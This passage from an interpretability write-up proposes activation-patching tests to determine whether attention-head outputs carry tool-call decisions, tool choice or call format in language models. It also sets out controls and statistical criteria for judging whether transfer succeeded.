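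Results from a tiny model trained on addition and subtraction were somewhat reassuring. In one of three training runs, the model stored the operation compactly in the residual stream, and intervening there overrode the instruction 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. The other two runs formed no compact state, so they could not be used to test the method. The successful intervention was also on the residual stream rather than an attention head.

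The study also acknowledges that it used fixed templates with 25 items per task, that many of its head-transfer results have no confidence intervals, and that it did not look for the same information in feed-forward blocks or larger groups of heads. A failed transfer therefore doesn't prove that a head has no role. The head may support a computation without specifying which one, or carry only part of a signal that several heads share. The results do show that evidence of necessity, decoding and repair is not enough to infer that a head's output carries an instruction that works in another prompt.

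### A proposed transfer test for tool use

The stress test did not include tool use. The following design is a proposal, and its examples are invented.

For the call decision, the source and target can be a contrast pair, such as "Save the function in solve.py", which produces a call, and "Discuss the function in solve.py", which produces text. The researcher copies the candidate head's output at the decision token from the source to the target, then measures the logit difference and the flip rate. If the repair test shows that the head matters at an earlier token, such as the verb, the researcher should patch that token instead.

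Each control has a counterpart here:

- **Same computation:** the source is another request that produces text. If it raises the call-opening marker as much as the real source, the patch carries general context.
- **Same answer:** the source asks the model to quote the call-opening marker in a text reply. If this works as well as a real call, the head carries the token and not the decision.
- **Matched random:** the change is a random vector of the same length. Moving the outputs of other heads in the same layer would be a useful addition.
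- **Format:** the source lists the same tools but asks for a JSON object as an ordinary reply. An equal effect points to structured output in general.

The tool-call vector of Gong and colleagues can also serve as a positive control. It is not a head's output, but adding it turns text replies into tool calls on prompts like these. This shows that an intervention can override the verb, which the stress test could not show for its real models.

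To test tool choice, the experiment uses source and target prompts that both produce calls but need different tools, and patches the head's output just before the tool's name. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the basic version of this experiment in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* and found a few heads in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B that change which tool the model prefers. In separate experiments, they used residual-stream vectors, which never switched the call between two tools whose names began with `get_`, because the first token was the same. The vectors also failed on near-synonyms such as `send_email` and `send_message`. The main test should therefore use tools with different first tokens and clearly different functions.

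A successful switch could still mean several things, because the source's tool has a function, a name and a place in the list. Giving the tools neutral names and rearranging them separates these possibilities:

| Position | Source prompt | Target prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `mint`: weather | `olive`: share prices |
| 2 | `cedar`: calendar | `cedar`: weather |
| 3 | `olive`: share prices | `mint`: calendar |
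| 4 | `river`: email | `river`: email |

The source request is about the weather, so the model calls `mint`. The target request is to send an email, so the model normally calls `river`. If the patched model calls `cedar`, the head's output carries the function the source request needs. If it calls `mint`, the output carries the name, and if it calls `olive`, the output carries the first position. Repeating the test with other assignments would rule out a preference for a particular name.

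To test for call format, the source uses calls written in Python and the target uses the JSON template. These results would support each claim, provided that they clearly exceed the controls:

| What the head's output carries | Call source, text target | Python call source, text target with JSON template | Source and target need different tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call decision | Target becomes a call | Target becomes a call in JSON | Target keeps its own tool |
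| Tool choice | Target stays text | Target stays text | Target switches to the tool with the source's function |
| Call format only | Marker rises no more than with the JSON reply | Tokens from the Python format rise | Target keeps its own tool |

Suppose call and text prompts differ by 6.0 in logit difference, and copying L25H6's output from a call into the target prompt raises the target's logit difference by 1.5, or 25% of that gap. If copying the output from an ordinary JSON reply raises it by 1.4, the call adds only 0.1 more, less than 2% of the gap. The output would then represent structured text much more than the decision to call a tool.

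*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, has a suitable procedure for choosing heads. It patched each of 1,152 heads on one set of prompt pairs, patched the top 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 heads together on a second set, and tested the chosen heads once on a third. It repeated every patch with random sets of heads of the same size. For tool use, the way the effect grows from one head to 128 would be as informative as the final score. If, for example, the top head flips 3% of decisions and the top 16 flip 80%, the signal is spread over several heads.

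Researchers should also decide in advance what counts as success. In its follow-up experiments, *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) counted a transfer score of at least 0.6 as substantial and one from 0.3 to 0.6 as partial. It counted anything lower, or any result whose confidence interval included zero, as null. Researchers should report an interval for null results too. If a patch flips none of $n$ independent prompts, the upper end of the exact 95% interval for its flip rate is $1-0.025^{1/n}$. This upper limit is 10.9% with 32 prompts, so a modest effect could go unnoticed, but it falls to 1.8% with 200.
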